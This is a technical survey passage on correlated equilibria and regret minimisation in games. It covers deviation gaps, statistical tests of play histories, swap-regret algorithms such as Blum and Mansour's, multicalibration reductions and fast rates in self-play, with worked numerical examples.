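| **1** | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| **2** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The rows for recommendations 3 and 4 contain only zeros, because the mediator never makes them. By symmetry, the column player's table is the same.

No column total is positive, so the distribution is an exact CCE. The best constant deviations, always playing 3 and always playing 4, earn 1.5, compared with 2 without deviating. Replacing action 1 with 3 gains 0.5, so the distribution is not a CE. Also replacing 2 with 4 raises the gain to 1. The deviation gap is therefore −0.5 for constant maps, 0.5 for internal maps and 1 for swaps.

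*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) calls an equilibrium strict if its gap is negative, so that obeying is better than every alternative. A negative gap leaves room for error in the payoffs. If every payoff in the four-action game were wrong by up to 0.25, a constant deviation's gain could change by at most 0.5, and the distribution would still be a CCE. The gap can be negative only if Φ leaves out obeying, because the gain from obeying is always zero.

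A player who learns only which cell of a partition contains the recommendation can exploit this mediator if the partition separates 1 from 2. For example, if the cells are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or {1} and {2, 3, 4}, the player gains 0.5 in each cell, so the gap is 1, the same as for swaps. If 1 and 2 share a cell, the player can do no better than obey, however finely the partition divides the other actions. Of the 15 partitions of the four actions, 10 separate 1 from 2 and therefore give a positive gap.

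All these gains are calculated with the other player obeying. If both players replaced 1 by 3 and 2 by 4, they would reach (3, 3) or (4, 4) and earn nothing. The test shows whether one player has a reason to disobey, not what would happen if both did.

### Testing a history of play

For a history, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the corresponding table is how much the learner would have gained in total by playing $b$ whenever they played $a$. If the learner uses the mixed strategy $x^t$ in round $t$, and action $b$ would have earned $u^t(b)$ in that round, this entry is $\sum_t x^t(a)\,[u^t(b) - u^t(a)]$. The largest column total is the external regret, and the sum of the row maxima is the swap regret.

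Suppose that a learner's history consists of three kinds of round, each making up a third of the $T$ rounds:

| Learner plays | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Utility of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The learner earns $T/3$, all of it from playing 3. Each fixed action would also have earned $T/3$, so the external regret is zero. Replacing 1 with 2 would have added $T/3$, as would replacing 2 with 1, so the internal regret is $T/3$. Making both replacements would have raised the learner's earnings to $T$, so the swap regret is $2T/3$.

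This calculation requires no knowledge of the other players' payoffs, but it requires the utilities of actions that the learner did not take, which an outside observer often lacks. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes that regulators audit pricing algorithms by estimating a seller's "calibrated regret", a form of swap regret that measures how much the seller would have gained by replacing some of its posted prices with others. Nobody can observe how much the seller would have sold at a different price, so the algorithm has to collect extra data to demonstrate that its regret is low. The paper proposes tests that any good algorithm could pass after a modification that adds little regret and requires little additional time. A seller whose plausible regret is at least twice the permitted level fails with high probability.

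Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, instead test the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data. They also show that external regret would be too weak a standard, because an opponent can manipulate some algorithms that have no external regret into posting prices above the competitive level. However, an algorithm can pass their audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are.

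### Average and conditional ε

"ε-correlated equilibrium" has more than one meaning. The definition used so far bounds a player's average gain over all recommendations. Another definition bounds the gain conditional on each recommendation, which is $g_i(a,b)$ divided by the probability $\mu_i(a)$ that the player hears $a$. *Correlated optimin* obtains the unconditional inequality for an exact CE by multiplying the conditional one by this probability. The multiplication leaves a bound of zero unchanged but turns a bound of ε into $\varepsilon\mu_i(a)$.

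The average gain can therefore be small even when a player would gain a lot by disobeying a rare recommendation. In the four-action game, let the mediator recommend 3 to both players with probability 0.999 and 1 to both with probability 0.001. A player who hears "3" earns nothing and can't do better, since the other player is also playing 3. A player who hears "1" can earn 3 instead of 2 by disobeying, so the conditional gain is 1, but the average gain is only 0.001. By the average definition this is a 0.001-correlated equilibrium, even though a player who hears "1" has as much reason to disobey as under the original mediator.

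Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, note that the conditional requirement is stronger. A swap's average gain is a weighted average of its conditional gains, so if no conditional gain exceeds ε, neither does the swap gap. Conversely, a swap gap of ε guarantees only that the conditional gain after $a$ is at most $\varepsilon/\mu_i(a)$. Anagnostides and colleagues prove their algorithm's guarantee for the conditional notion and their hardness results for the average one, which makes both stronger.

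Low regret limits only the average gain from deviating. If a learner has swap regret of 0.001 per round, an action they take once in a thousand rounds may still be a serious mistake every time. The average is the right measure of how much a player loses by obeying throughout, but predicting whether they will obey a particular recommendation requires the conditional gain, which is the expected gain from deviating given that recommendation.

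### Single changes and complete rules

The average ε also depends on whether a definition bounds single changes or complete swaps. Marris and colleagues bound single entries of the gain table, which they find easier to compute with than conditional gains. In *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games*, Ganor and Karthik C. S. (2017) call the version for complete swaps "rule correlated equilibrium" to distinguish it from the version for single changes.

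The swap gap can be as large as $m$ times the internal gap, where $m$ is the number of actions. In a game with 100 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, an internal gap of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the swap gap is at most 1, which is true of any distribution.

*Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* calls the single-change definition vacuous when ε is fixed and the number of actions is large, since a mediator can meet it by spreading the recommendations evenly over many actions. Results about approximate equilibria have to account for this. Ganor and Karthik C. S. prove that two players with $N$ actions each may have to exchange a number of bits proportional to $N$ to find an approximate CE, but only for ε up to $1/(24N^3)$. At $\varepsilon = 1/N$, every game has a trivial solution under the single-change definition, which the players can find without communicating.

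Since the same table gives both gaps, there is little reason to report the internal one alone.

### Joint play and separate frequencies

Testing the players' separate frequencies as if they were independent can reject a distribution that is an equilibrium, and would do so for the alternating drivers. In the original version of the four-action example, each player would earn 1 on average from independent recommendations but 1.5 from always playing 3, so the product of the frequencies is not even a CCE.

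Checking only the product of the players' action frequencies can also make a history of play look like an equilibrium when it isn't. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 earns 1 if the coins match, player 2 earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns 0. Suppose both show heads in odd rounds and tails in even rounds. Each player shows each side half the time, and the product of these frequencies is the game's Nash equilibrium. But player 2 has lost every round and would have won half of them by always showing heads.

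Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, use the product of the players' individual action frequencies only to test for Nash equilibrium, which assumes that players act independently. To test for CE and CCE, they use the frequencies of whole combinations of actions.

### How many observations a test needs

Babichenko and colleagues explain that an observer cannot reliably tell from a finite number of draws whether an unknown distribution is an equilibrium, because some equilibria have non-equilibria arbitrarily close to them. They instead ask for a test that accepts distributions with a gap of at most $\delta$, rejects those with a gap above $\delta + \varepsilon$, and may give either answer in between. The observer can do this by computing the gap of the observed frequencies and accepting if it is at most $\delta +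 \varepsilon/2$.

Suppose that there are $n$ players with $m$ actions each, that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that the test may err with probability $\alpha$. Then the number of observations $k$ should satisfy

$$k > \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,(\ln m + \ln n - \ln \alpha) \;\text{ for CCE}, \qquad k > \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,(m \ln m + \ln n - \ln \alpha) \;\text{ for CE}.$$

For any one deviation, the observed gain is an average of $k$ independent numbers between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it exceeds the true gain by at least $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $e^{-k\varepsilon^2/8}$, and the same bound holds for falling short by that much. The test must keep these errors unlikely across all deviations at once, which means $nm$ constant maps for CCE and $nm^m$ swaps for CE. With two players, 100 actions each, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formulas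 give about 6,600 observations for CCE and 371,000 for CE.

Too small a sample can make an exact CE appear to fail the test. Babichenko and colleagues add a label from 1 to $m$ to each player's action in matching pennies, with no effect on the payoffs. A mediator picks one label at random for both players and chooses their sides of the coin independently. This is an exact CE, since the label carries no information about the other player's side. After $m$ draws, about $m/e$ of the labels, or 37%, have come up exactly once. Each of these labels appears in the record with only one side of the opponent's coin, so a swap that responds to labels appears profitable. When $m$ is large, the observed gap is almost certain to exceed $1/(4e)$, or about 0.09. Any test that distinguishes exact CE from distributions with a gap above 1/2, and errs at most a quarter of the time, needs at least $\sqrt{m/2}$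 observations.

These results assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, and learners who adjust their strategies violate that assumption. Computing regret from a complete record does not require independence or a fixed distribution, because regret is defined on the recorded rounds.

### The last round and the average

Checking only the latest round of a learning process for gains from constant deviations tests for a Nash equilibrium, because the players choose independently within a round. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* uses this to explain why learners can't in general expect low regret after one round. If they had it, they would have solved the much harder problem of finding an approximate Nash equilibrium.

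Suppose the players in matching pennies cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails. After every complete cycle, their average joint play is the Nash equilibrium, so its gap is zero for every Φ. Yet in each round, including the last, the loser would have gained 1 by showing the other side.

Neither the last round nor a selected subset of rounds determines the regret over the whole history. The three-action history may end with a round in which the learner plays 3 and earns the maximum, even though its swap regret is $2T/3$. Its external regret is zero over all $T$ rounds, but $T/3$ over the $2T/3$ rounds in which the learner did not play 3.

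## Learning an equilibrium by minimising regret

If every player has low Φ-regret, their average joint play is close to a Φ-equilibrium. Players can therefore find one by each running an algorithm that minimises Φ-regret, without knowing each other's payoffs. In round $t$, a player with $m$ actions plays a mixed strategy $x^t$ and then sees the utility vector $u^t \in [0,1]^m$, which lists what each action would have earned. The player earns $\langle x^t, u^t \rangle = \sum_a x^t(a)\,u^t(a)$.

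### External regret and multiplicative weights

The standard algorithm for minimising external regret is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. Every action starts with a weight of 1. In each round the player plays each action with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies the weight of every action $a$ by $e^{\eta u^t(a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number called the learning rate.

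To bound the regret, we track the total weight, which starts at $m$. In round $t$ it grows by the factor $\sum_a x^t(a)\,e^{\eta u^t(a)}$. Since $e^z \le 1 + z + z^2$ for $z$ between 0 and 1, and $1 + z \le e^z$, this factor is at most $\exp\big(\eta \langle x^t, u^t\rangle + \eta^2 \max_a u^t(a)^2\big)$. After $T$ rounds the total weight is at least the weight of any single action $b$, which is $\exp\big(\eta \sum_t u^t(b)\big)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

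$$\sum_t u^t(b) - \sum_t \langle x^t, u^t\rangle \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \eta \sum_t \max_a u^t(a)^2 .$$

The last sum is at most $T$, so with $\eta = \sqrt{\ln m / T}$ the external regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln m}$. *Learning and Correlated Equilibria* (Hoefer, 2019) gives the same bound for a close variant. With 100 actions, the regret per round is at most 0.01 after about 184,000 rounds. If an adversary chooses the utilities, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

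The tutorial chapter *Introduction* points out that the swap regret of multiplicative weights can still grow linearly in $T$. This needs at least three actions, because with two the swap regret is at most twice the bound on external regret. Suppose the utilities change twice, after each third of the rounds:

| Rounds | Utility of 1 | Utility of 2 | Utility of 3 | Learner mostly plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
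| First third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Last third | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

The weights depend only on each action's total utility so far. During the second third, action 1 has the highest total until action 2 catches up at the end. During the last third, action 2 has the highest total, although action 3 is better in every round. The learner earns about $T/3 + T/6 = T/2$, the same as always playing 2, so it has almost no external regret. But the learner hardly played 2 before the last third, so replacing 2 with 3 would have added about $T/6$.

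### From Φ-regret to external regret

Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning in Convex Games*, showed how to turn an algorithm for external regret into one for Φ-regret. The trick is to run the external-regret algorithm on deviations instead of actions. Call this algorithm $\mathcal{R}$. Each round has three steps:

1. $\mathcal{R}$ outputs a deviation $\phi^t \in \Phi$.
2. The player finds a fixed point of that deviation, a strategy $x^t$ with $\phi^t(x^t) = x^t$, and plays it.
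3. The player observes $u^t$ and feeds $\mathcal{R}$ the utility that every deviation $\phi$ would have earned, $U^t(\phi) = \langle \phi(x^t), u^t\rangle$.

If Φ is a finite list of maps, $\mathcal{R}$ outputs a probability distribution over the list, and $\phi^t$ is the average of the maps weighted by that distribution.

The player's Φ-regret is exactly the external regret of $\mathcal{R}$. By definition, the latter compares the best single deviation with the deviations that $\mathcal{R}$ chose:

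$$\max_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_t U^t(\phi) - \sum_t U^t(\phi^t) = \max_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_t \langle \phi(x^t), u^t\rangle - \sum_t \langle \phi^t(x^t), u^t\rangle .$$

Because $x^t$ is a fixed point of $\phi^t$, the last term equals $\sum_t \langle x^t, u^t\rangle$, the player's total utility. The right-hand side is therefore Φ-regret, by definition.

The player plays a fixed point of the deviation that $\mathcal{R}$ currently selects, so applying that deviation would leave the player's strategy unchanged, whatever the utilities turn out to be. The fixed point of a constant map is the strategy to which it sends everything. If Φ contains only constant maps, the player therefore plays the strategies that $\mathcal{R}$ selects, and the construction reduces to ordinary external-regret minimisation.

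Approximate fixed points are enough. Gordon and colleagues allow an error of $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. Over $T$ rounds, these errors add up to at most $2\sqrt{T}$, so they increase the regret by at most a constant times $\sqrt{T}$.

### What a larger Φ costs

The reduction requires external-regret minimisation over Φ and a way to compute fixed points, and both can become harder as Φ grows.

A player can minimise regret over a finite Φ by running multiplicative weights with one weight per deviation. *Hedging in games* (2020) describes an old algorithm that does this for all $m^m$ swap maps. Since $\ln(m^m) = m \ln m$, the regret bound for multiplicative weights is only $2\sqrt{T m \ln m}$, but a player with ten actions would have to update ten billion weights per round. Restricting Φ to internal maps cuts this to 90 weights, though the bound then applies only to internal regret.

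Describing Φ by constraints instead of listing maps can help. Gordon and colleagues consider the linear maps from a $d$-dimensional cube, centred at the origin, to itself. This set has $(2d)^d$ corners, about $10^{13}$ when $d = 10$, and an earlier algorithm takes time that grows with the number of corners. But each map is a $d \times d$ matrix that satisfies linear constraints. An algorithm that works with the $d^2$ entries of this matrix, 100 when $d = 10$, takes only time polynomial in $d$.

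Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. If the map is linear and the set is a polytope, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. For general continuous maps, finding a fixed point is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. A player who randomises over strategies can use an expected fixed point instead, which is easier to compute.

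Hazan and Kale, in *Computational Equivalence of Fixed Points and No Regret Algorithms* (2007), asked whether an algorithm could avoid computing fixed points. They proved that, for a finite set Φ of continuous maps, an efficient no-Φ-regret algorithm exists if and only if one can efficiently approximate a fixed point of every weighted average of maps in Φ.

To find a fixed point of such an average $\phi_0$ with a no-Φ-regret algorithm, let the algorithm choose $x^t$ and check whether $\phi_0$ moves $x^t$ by more than ε. If it does not, $x^t$ is an approximate fixed point and we can stop. Otherwise, give the algorithm the payoff function

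$$f^t(x) = \frac{\langle \phi_0(x^t) - x^t,\; x - x^t\rangle}{\lVert \phi_0(x^t) - x^t\rVert} ,$$

which rewards movement in the direction in which $\phi_0$ moves $x^t$. The algorithm earns $f^t(x^t) = 0$, while applying $\phi_0$ would have earned $\lVert \phi_0(x^t) - x^t\rVert > \varepsilon$. After $T$ such rounds, $\phi_0$ would have gained more than $\varepsilon T$, and so would at least one of the maps in the average. If the algorithm's regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, this cannot continue for more than $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ rounds.

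Minimising Φ-regret is therefore PPAD-hard for some sets of continuous deviations. Hazan and Kale give the example of a Φ containing a map whose fixed points are the Nash equilibria of a game. Their proof relies on the algorithm having low regret against any sequence of payoffs, including one constructed round by round from the algorithm's own choices, so it does not settle whether players could reach a Φ-equilibrium efficiently when they only face each other.

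### Blum and Mansour's algorithm for swap regret

For swap regret in a matrix game, neither the optimisation nor the fixed point is difficult. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found an efficient algorithm before the general reduction existed, and Farina presents it as a special case of that reduction.

We can again write a random swap map as a matrix $M$, this time with the probabilities of each replacement for action $a$ in column $a$, so that the map turns a mixed strategy $x$ into $Mx$. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) notes in deriving the algorithm that the columns do not constrain each other. This means that $m$ external-regret learners can choose one column each. The matrix describes a Markov chain, a process that jumps from action to action with the given probabilities. The fixed point that the player needs is the chain's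 stationary distribution, which one more jump leaves unchanged. We can find it by solving a system of linear equations.

With two actions, suppose the learner for action 1 outputs $(0.7, 0.3)$ and the learner for action 2 outputs $(0.4, 0.6)$. The player has to solve

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

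The first row gives $0.3\,x_1 = 0.4\,x_2$, so the player plays $(4/7, 3/7)$. If the utility vector turns out to be $(1, 0)$, the player earns 4/7. Each learner receives the utility vector multiplied by the probability of the action it is responsible for:

| | Learner for action 1 | Learner for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Probability of its action | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Utility vector received | (4/7, 0) | (3/7, 0) |
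| Utility earned | 0.7 × 4/7 = 14/35 | 0.4 × 3/7 = 6/35 |

Together the learners earn 20/35 = 4/7, the same as the player earned. If both use multiplicative weights with $\eta = 0.5$, their next outputs are about $(0.756, 0.244)$ and $(0.452, 0.548)$. The new stationary distribution is about $(0.65, 0.35)$, so the player has shifted towards the action that did well.

In general, let $p_a^t$ be the output of the learner for action $a$ in round $t$. The gain from always applying a fixed matrix $M$ with columns $p_a$ is

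$$\sum_t \langle Mx^t - x^t, u^t\rangle = \sum_a \sum_t \big\langle p_a - p_a^t,\; x^t(a)\,u^t\big\rangle ,$$

because $x^t = \sum_a x^t(a)\,p_a^t$. We can choose each $p_a$ separately to maximise its part of the sum, and the maximum of that part is the external regret of the learner for action $a$. The player's swap regret is therefore the sum of the learners' external regrets.

Each learner's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln m}$, which gives a total of $2m\sqrt{T \ln m}$. This bound is wasteful, since the learners share a single utility vector and most of them receive only a small part of it. The utilities that the learner for action $a$ receives in round $t$ are at most $x^t(a)$. If all learners use the same $\eta$, the inequality for multiplicative weights gives

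$$\text{swap regret} \;\le\; \frac{m \ln m}{\eta} + \eta \sum_t \sum_a x^t(a)^2 \;\le\; \frac{m \ln m}{\eta} + \eta T .$$

The last step holds because the squares of probabilities that sum to one add up to at most one. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{m \ln m / T}$ gives a bound of $2\sqrt{T m \ln m}$. This matches the bound for running multiplicative weights on all $m^m$ swap maps, but the player keeps only $m^2$ weights.

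Under these bounds, reaching a given regret per round takes $m$ times as many rounds for swap regret as for external regret. With 100 actions and a target of 0.01, that is about 18 million rounds instead of 184,000. The wasteful bound would have given 1.8 billion. When $m$ is extremely large, other algorithms such as TreeSwap depend much less on $m$, but Fishelson and colleagues note that the number of rounds they need is exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

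An opponent can manipulate a group of learners by exploiting how they learn, even when each learner has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which two players want to match a third player's action, while the third player wants the two of them to disagree. It proves that the third player can manipulate them jointly even if both use Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

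### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, from 2000, needs no fixed points. Let $r(a,b)$ be how much more the player would have gained per round so far, on average, by playing $b$ every time they played $a$. A player who has just played $a$ switches to each other action $b$ with probability $\max(r(a,b), 0)/\mu$ and otherwise repeats $a$. The constant $\mu$ must be large enough that the probability of repeating $a$ is always positive. With three actions, $\mu = 5$, $r(1,2) = 0.2$ and $r(1,3) = 0.1$, a player who has just played 1 switches to 2 with probability 0.04, switches to 3 with probability 0.02 and repeats 1 with probability 0.94.

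This is very simple, but it makes the player predictable. Suppose the player wins a round of matching pennies by showing the same side as the opponent, and the opponent always shows the opposite of the player's previous side. The player then wins only when switching sides. With $\mu = 3$, the process settles where each of the two regrets is 3/8 and the player switches with probability $\tfrac{3}{8} / 3 = \tfrac{1}{8}$. The player loses seven rounds in eight, and the regret per round does not fall to zero. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof of convergence to correlated equilibrium assumes that all players use regret matching, in which case nobody exploits this predictability.

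A player can also treat the switching probabilities as a Markov chain and play its stationary distribution, instead of taking a single step from the last action. In the matching-pennies example the two regrets are equal, so the player would show each side with probability 1/2 regardless of their last action, and the opponent could no longer exploit them. Hazan and Kale write that Greenwald and Jafari's Φ-regret algorithm builds on Hart and Mas-Colell's work in this way, and computes fixed points by finding stationary distributions.

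### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had used a different method in 1997, in which each player forecasts how the others will act in each round and plays a best response to the forecast. The forecasts have to be calibrated. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

In chicken, a driver should go when the forecast probability that the other driver will stop is above 5/6. If the driver's forecasts are calibrated, the other driver stopped in about 90% of the rounds with a forecast of 0.9, so going earned about $0.9 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ per round in those rounds, while stopping would have earned nothing. By the same reasoning, the driver's action at every other forecast was a best response to what happened in the rounds with that forecast, so replacing one action with another could not have gained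 much. The driver therefore has no internal regret, and if everyone plays this way, the average joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

Finding calibrated forecasts is the difficult part. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* credits Foster and Vohra with the first randomised calibration algorithms. It lists internal-regret minimisation among the later techniques, so minimising internal regret can also produce calibrated forecasts. It shows that an efficient algorithm for even a weak form of calibration, with a low error rate, would make approximate Nash equilibria easy to compute, and every problem in PPAD would then have a polynomial-time algorithm.

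### A reduction through multicalibration

A player who only wants low Φ-regret does not need fully calibrated forecasts. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) replaces calibration with multicalibration, which requires forecasts to pass only a chosen set of tests.

In their method, the player forecasts the utility vector itself. Let $p^t$ be the forecast, and let $\sigma(p^t)$ be the strategy that would earn the most if the forecast were correct. The player plays $\sigma(p^t)$. Every deviation $\phi$ gives one test,

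$$h_\phi(p) = \phi(\sigma(p)) - \sigma(p) ,$$

which is the change that $\phi$ would make to the player's strategy. The forecasts pass the test if the total error $\sum_t \langle h_\phi(p^t), u^t - p^t\rangle$ grows more slowly than $T$. The regret for not using $\phi$ then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_t \langle h_\phi(p^t), u^t\rangle = \sum_t \langle h_\phi(p^t), u^t - p^t\rangle + \sum_t \langle h_\phi(p^t), p^t\rangle .$$

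The first part is the forecasting error. The second is at most zero because $\sigma(p^t)$ is the best strategy according to the forecast, so no deviation has a higher forecast payoff. The Φ-regret is therefore at most the largest forecasting error over all the tests. If the player draws each forecast at random, the same argument applies to expected values.

In a matrix game, $\sigma(p)$ is a single action. The forecasts pass the tests for internal maps if, for each action $a$, they do not underestimate the average advantage of any other action $b$ over $a$ in the rounds where $\sigma(p) = a$. In chicken, this requires the forecasts to be right on average over the rounds in which the driver goes, and also over those in which the driver stops. Foster and Vohra's method requires them to be right separately for each forecast probability.

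To produce such forecasts, Farina and Perdomo run an external-regret algorithm over the set of tests. In each round it outputs a test $h^t$, and the forecaster chooses a probability distribution over forecasts for which the expected error $\langle h^t(p), u - p\rangle$ is at most slightly above zero for every possible $u$. Finding this distribution means solving an expected variational inequality, which replaces finding a fixed point. Since the expected error on $h^t$ is never much above zero, the total error on any test in the set is at most the algorithm's regret plus a small approximation error. The tutorial chapter *Phi-Regret and Multicalibration* explains that efficient algorithms for expected variational inequalities exist for general compact convex sets. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, conversely, an efficient multicalibrated forecaster yields an efficient way to solve these inequalities.

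The main advantage of the multicalibration route over the older reduction is that the external-regret algorithm can work with a larger and simpler set than Φ. In the older reduction, the algorithm has to output a valid deviation, because otherwise a fixed point might not exist. For linear deviations on a complicated strategy set, even deciding which matrices are valid can be hard. The multicalibration route can use all matrices up to a certain size, whether or not they map the strategy set into itself, and ordinary gradient descent handles these easily. However, *Phi-Regret and Multicalibration* notes that nobody knows whether forecasting also leads to fast algorithms for computing a Φ-equilibrium directly, without repeated play.

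### Faster learning when all players cooperate

Regret bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ hold even when an adversary chooses the utilities. When all players use the same kind of algorithm (self-play), the utilities are more predictable, because a player's utility vector changes only as fast as the others' strategies do. Optimistic algorithms use this by treating the latest utility vector as a forecast of the next one. In optimistic multiplicative weights, for example, the player counts the latest utilities twice.

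For swap regret, optimistic algorithms can satisfy a bound of the form

$$\text{SwapReg}_i \;\le\; A \log T + B \sum_t \sum_{j \ne i} \lVert x_j^t - x_j^{t-1}\rVert^2 - C \sum_t \lVert x_i^t - x_i^{t-1}\rVert^2 .$$

The bound on a player's regret rises when the others move, because their movement makes the forecasts worse, and falls when the player itself moves. With a small enough learning rate, $C$ is greater than $(n-1)B$, so the decreases outweigh the increases when we add up the bounds for all $n$ players. Swap regret is never negative, because obeying is one of the swap maps, so the total squared movement over all $T$ rounds is at most of order $\log T$. Substituting this back into the bound shows that each player's swap regret is also at most of order $\log T$.

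This argument does not work for external regret, which can be very negative. For example, the drivers in chicken who take turns going each have an external regret of $-T/2$.

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) were the first to reach logarithmic swap regret, in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*. Their algorithm also keeps swap regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against an adversary. One difficulty in combining optimism with Blum and Mansour's algorithm is that a small change in the matrix can cause a large change in its stationary distribution. The 2022 algorithm uses a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. This keeps the relative changes in the matrix entries small, so the stationary distribution also changes slowly.

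Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, describe two further improvements from 2026. Taira Tsuchiya combined the log barrier with an entropy penalty and reduced the factor of $\log T$ to its square root. Tung Mai then removed the dependence on $T$ altogether, with more elaborate forecasts that use more than the latest utilities. The progress for matrix games has been as follows, leaving out factors that depend on the size of the game:

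| Year | Swap regret after $T$ rounds of self-play | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $T^{1/4}$ | *Hedging in games* |
| 2021 | $\log^4 T$ | *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* |
| 2022 | $\log T$ | Anagnostides and colleagues |
| 2026 | $\sqrt{\log T}$ | Tsuchiya |
| 2026 | Constant | Mai |

If the regret is constant, the average joint play has a deviation gap of order $1/T$. Halving the gap then takes twice as many rounds, compared with four times as many when regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Mai's constant is polynomial in the numbers of players and actions, so the bound is not useful when the actions are exponentially many plans. A variant of the algorithm also guarantees swap regret of order $\sqrt{Tm\log m}$ against an adversary.

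Two earlier constant-regret results have restrictions. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes that if players don't coordinate their updates, one version of multiplicative weights from 2022 guarantees constant regret only on a selected subset of the rounds. According to Pollatos and Marchesi, a 2025 result covers only games in which the players' external regrets always sum to at least zero. The alternating drivers show that Chicken is not such a game. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives an algorithm with logarithmic swap regret that doesn't need the range of the utilities in advance.

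External regret in self-play can also stay constant as $T$ grows. Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, prove a bound of $5120\sqrt{n}\ln m$ for $n$ players with up to $m$ actions each. They start from optimistic multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate, whose regret doesn't grow with $T$ either but can be exponential in $nm$. To avoid this, they reduce a player's learning rate when the player is doing much better than every fixed action, which keeps the players in balance.

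A regret bound with a better rate in $T$ can still require more rounds to guarantee a given gap. With $n = 2$ players and $m = 100$ actions each, Ha and Luo's regret bound is about 33,000, so it guarantees a gap of 0.01 for coarse correlated equilibrium only after 3.3 million rounds. The ordinary bound for multiplicative weights guarantees it after 184,000. Ha and Luo's bound requires fewer rounds only for gaps below about 0.0006, although their algorithm may do much better than its bound. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) obtains a smaller constant, with a gap of at most $96\sqrt{n}\,(2 + \log m)/T$, or about $900/T$ in this case.

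All of these fast rates depend on what the other players do. *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* (2024) criticises results about optimistic algorithms for assuming that the players coordinate on a specific algorithm, and aims instead to derive good behaviour from a general property such as having no swap regret. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, likewise stress that the speed-up is limited to players who fully follow the prescribed algorithm. They design algorithms whose swap regret increases gradually as the players depart further from the prescription. This limitation matters mainly when the players are separate parties who choose their own algorithms, because someone who simulates all the players to find an equilibrium can make every one of them follow the algorithm.

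### How few rounds could be enough?

After $T$ rounds of learning, the average joint play is an equal mixture of $T$ distributions, and the players act independently in each one. Learners who reached a correlated equilibrium in very few rounds would therefore have found one that is a mixture of very few such distributions. *Computational Lower Bounds for Regret Minimization in Normal-Form Games* studies how hard such equilibria are to find in two-player games. Its bounds apply even if the players know the whole game and can coordinate before they start.

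The bounds are unconditional but cover only a certain class of algorithms. An algorithm in this class first solves a sum-of-squares relaxation, which approximates the problem by a semidefinite program whose size increases with a parameter called the degree. It must then construct an equilibrium from the relaxed solution, with no further access to the game except through an oracle that accepts or rejects the candidates it proposes. The paper constructs a large family of games that all have a relaxed solution in common, but no two of them share an approximate equilibrium of the required kind. The relaxed solution therefore does not identify which game the algorithm faces, and each rejected candidate rules out at most one game.

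With $m$ actions per player, the paper obtains two results of this type:

| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Number of rounds $T$ | The algorithm needs either degree | or oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/m^c$ | $m^{1-o(1)}$ | $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{\log m \log\log m})}$ | $2^{\Omega(m)}$ |
| $1/(\log m)^c$ | $\log m$ | $\Omega(\log m/\log\log m)$ | $m^{\Omega(\log m)}$ |

Here $c$ is a positive constant. For high accuracy, algorithms in this class therefore cannot efficiently find a correlated equilibrium that corresponds to far fewer than $m$ rounds. Such a bound could not be much stronger, because any joint distribution for two players is a mixture of $m$ independent ones if the weights may be unequal, and linear programming finds an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

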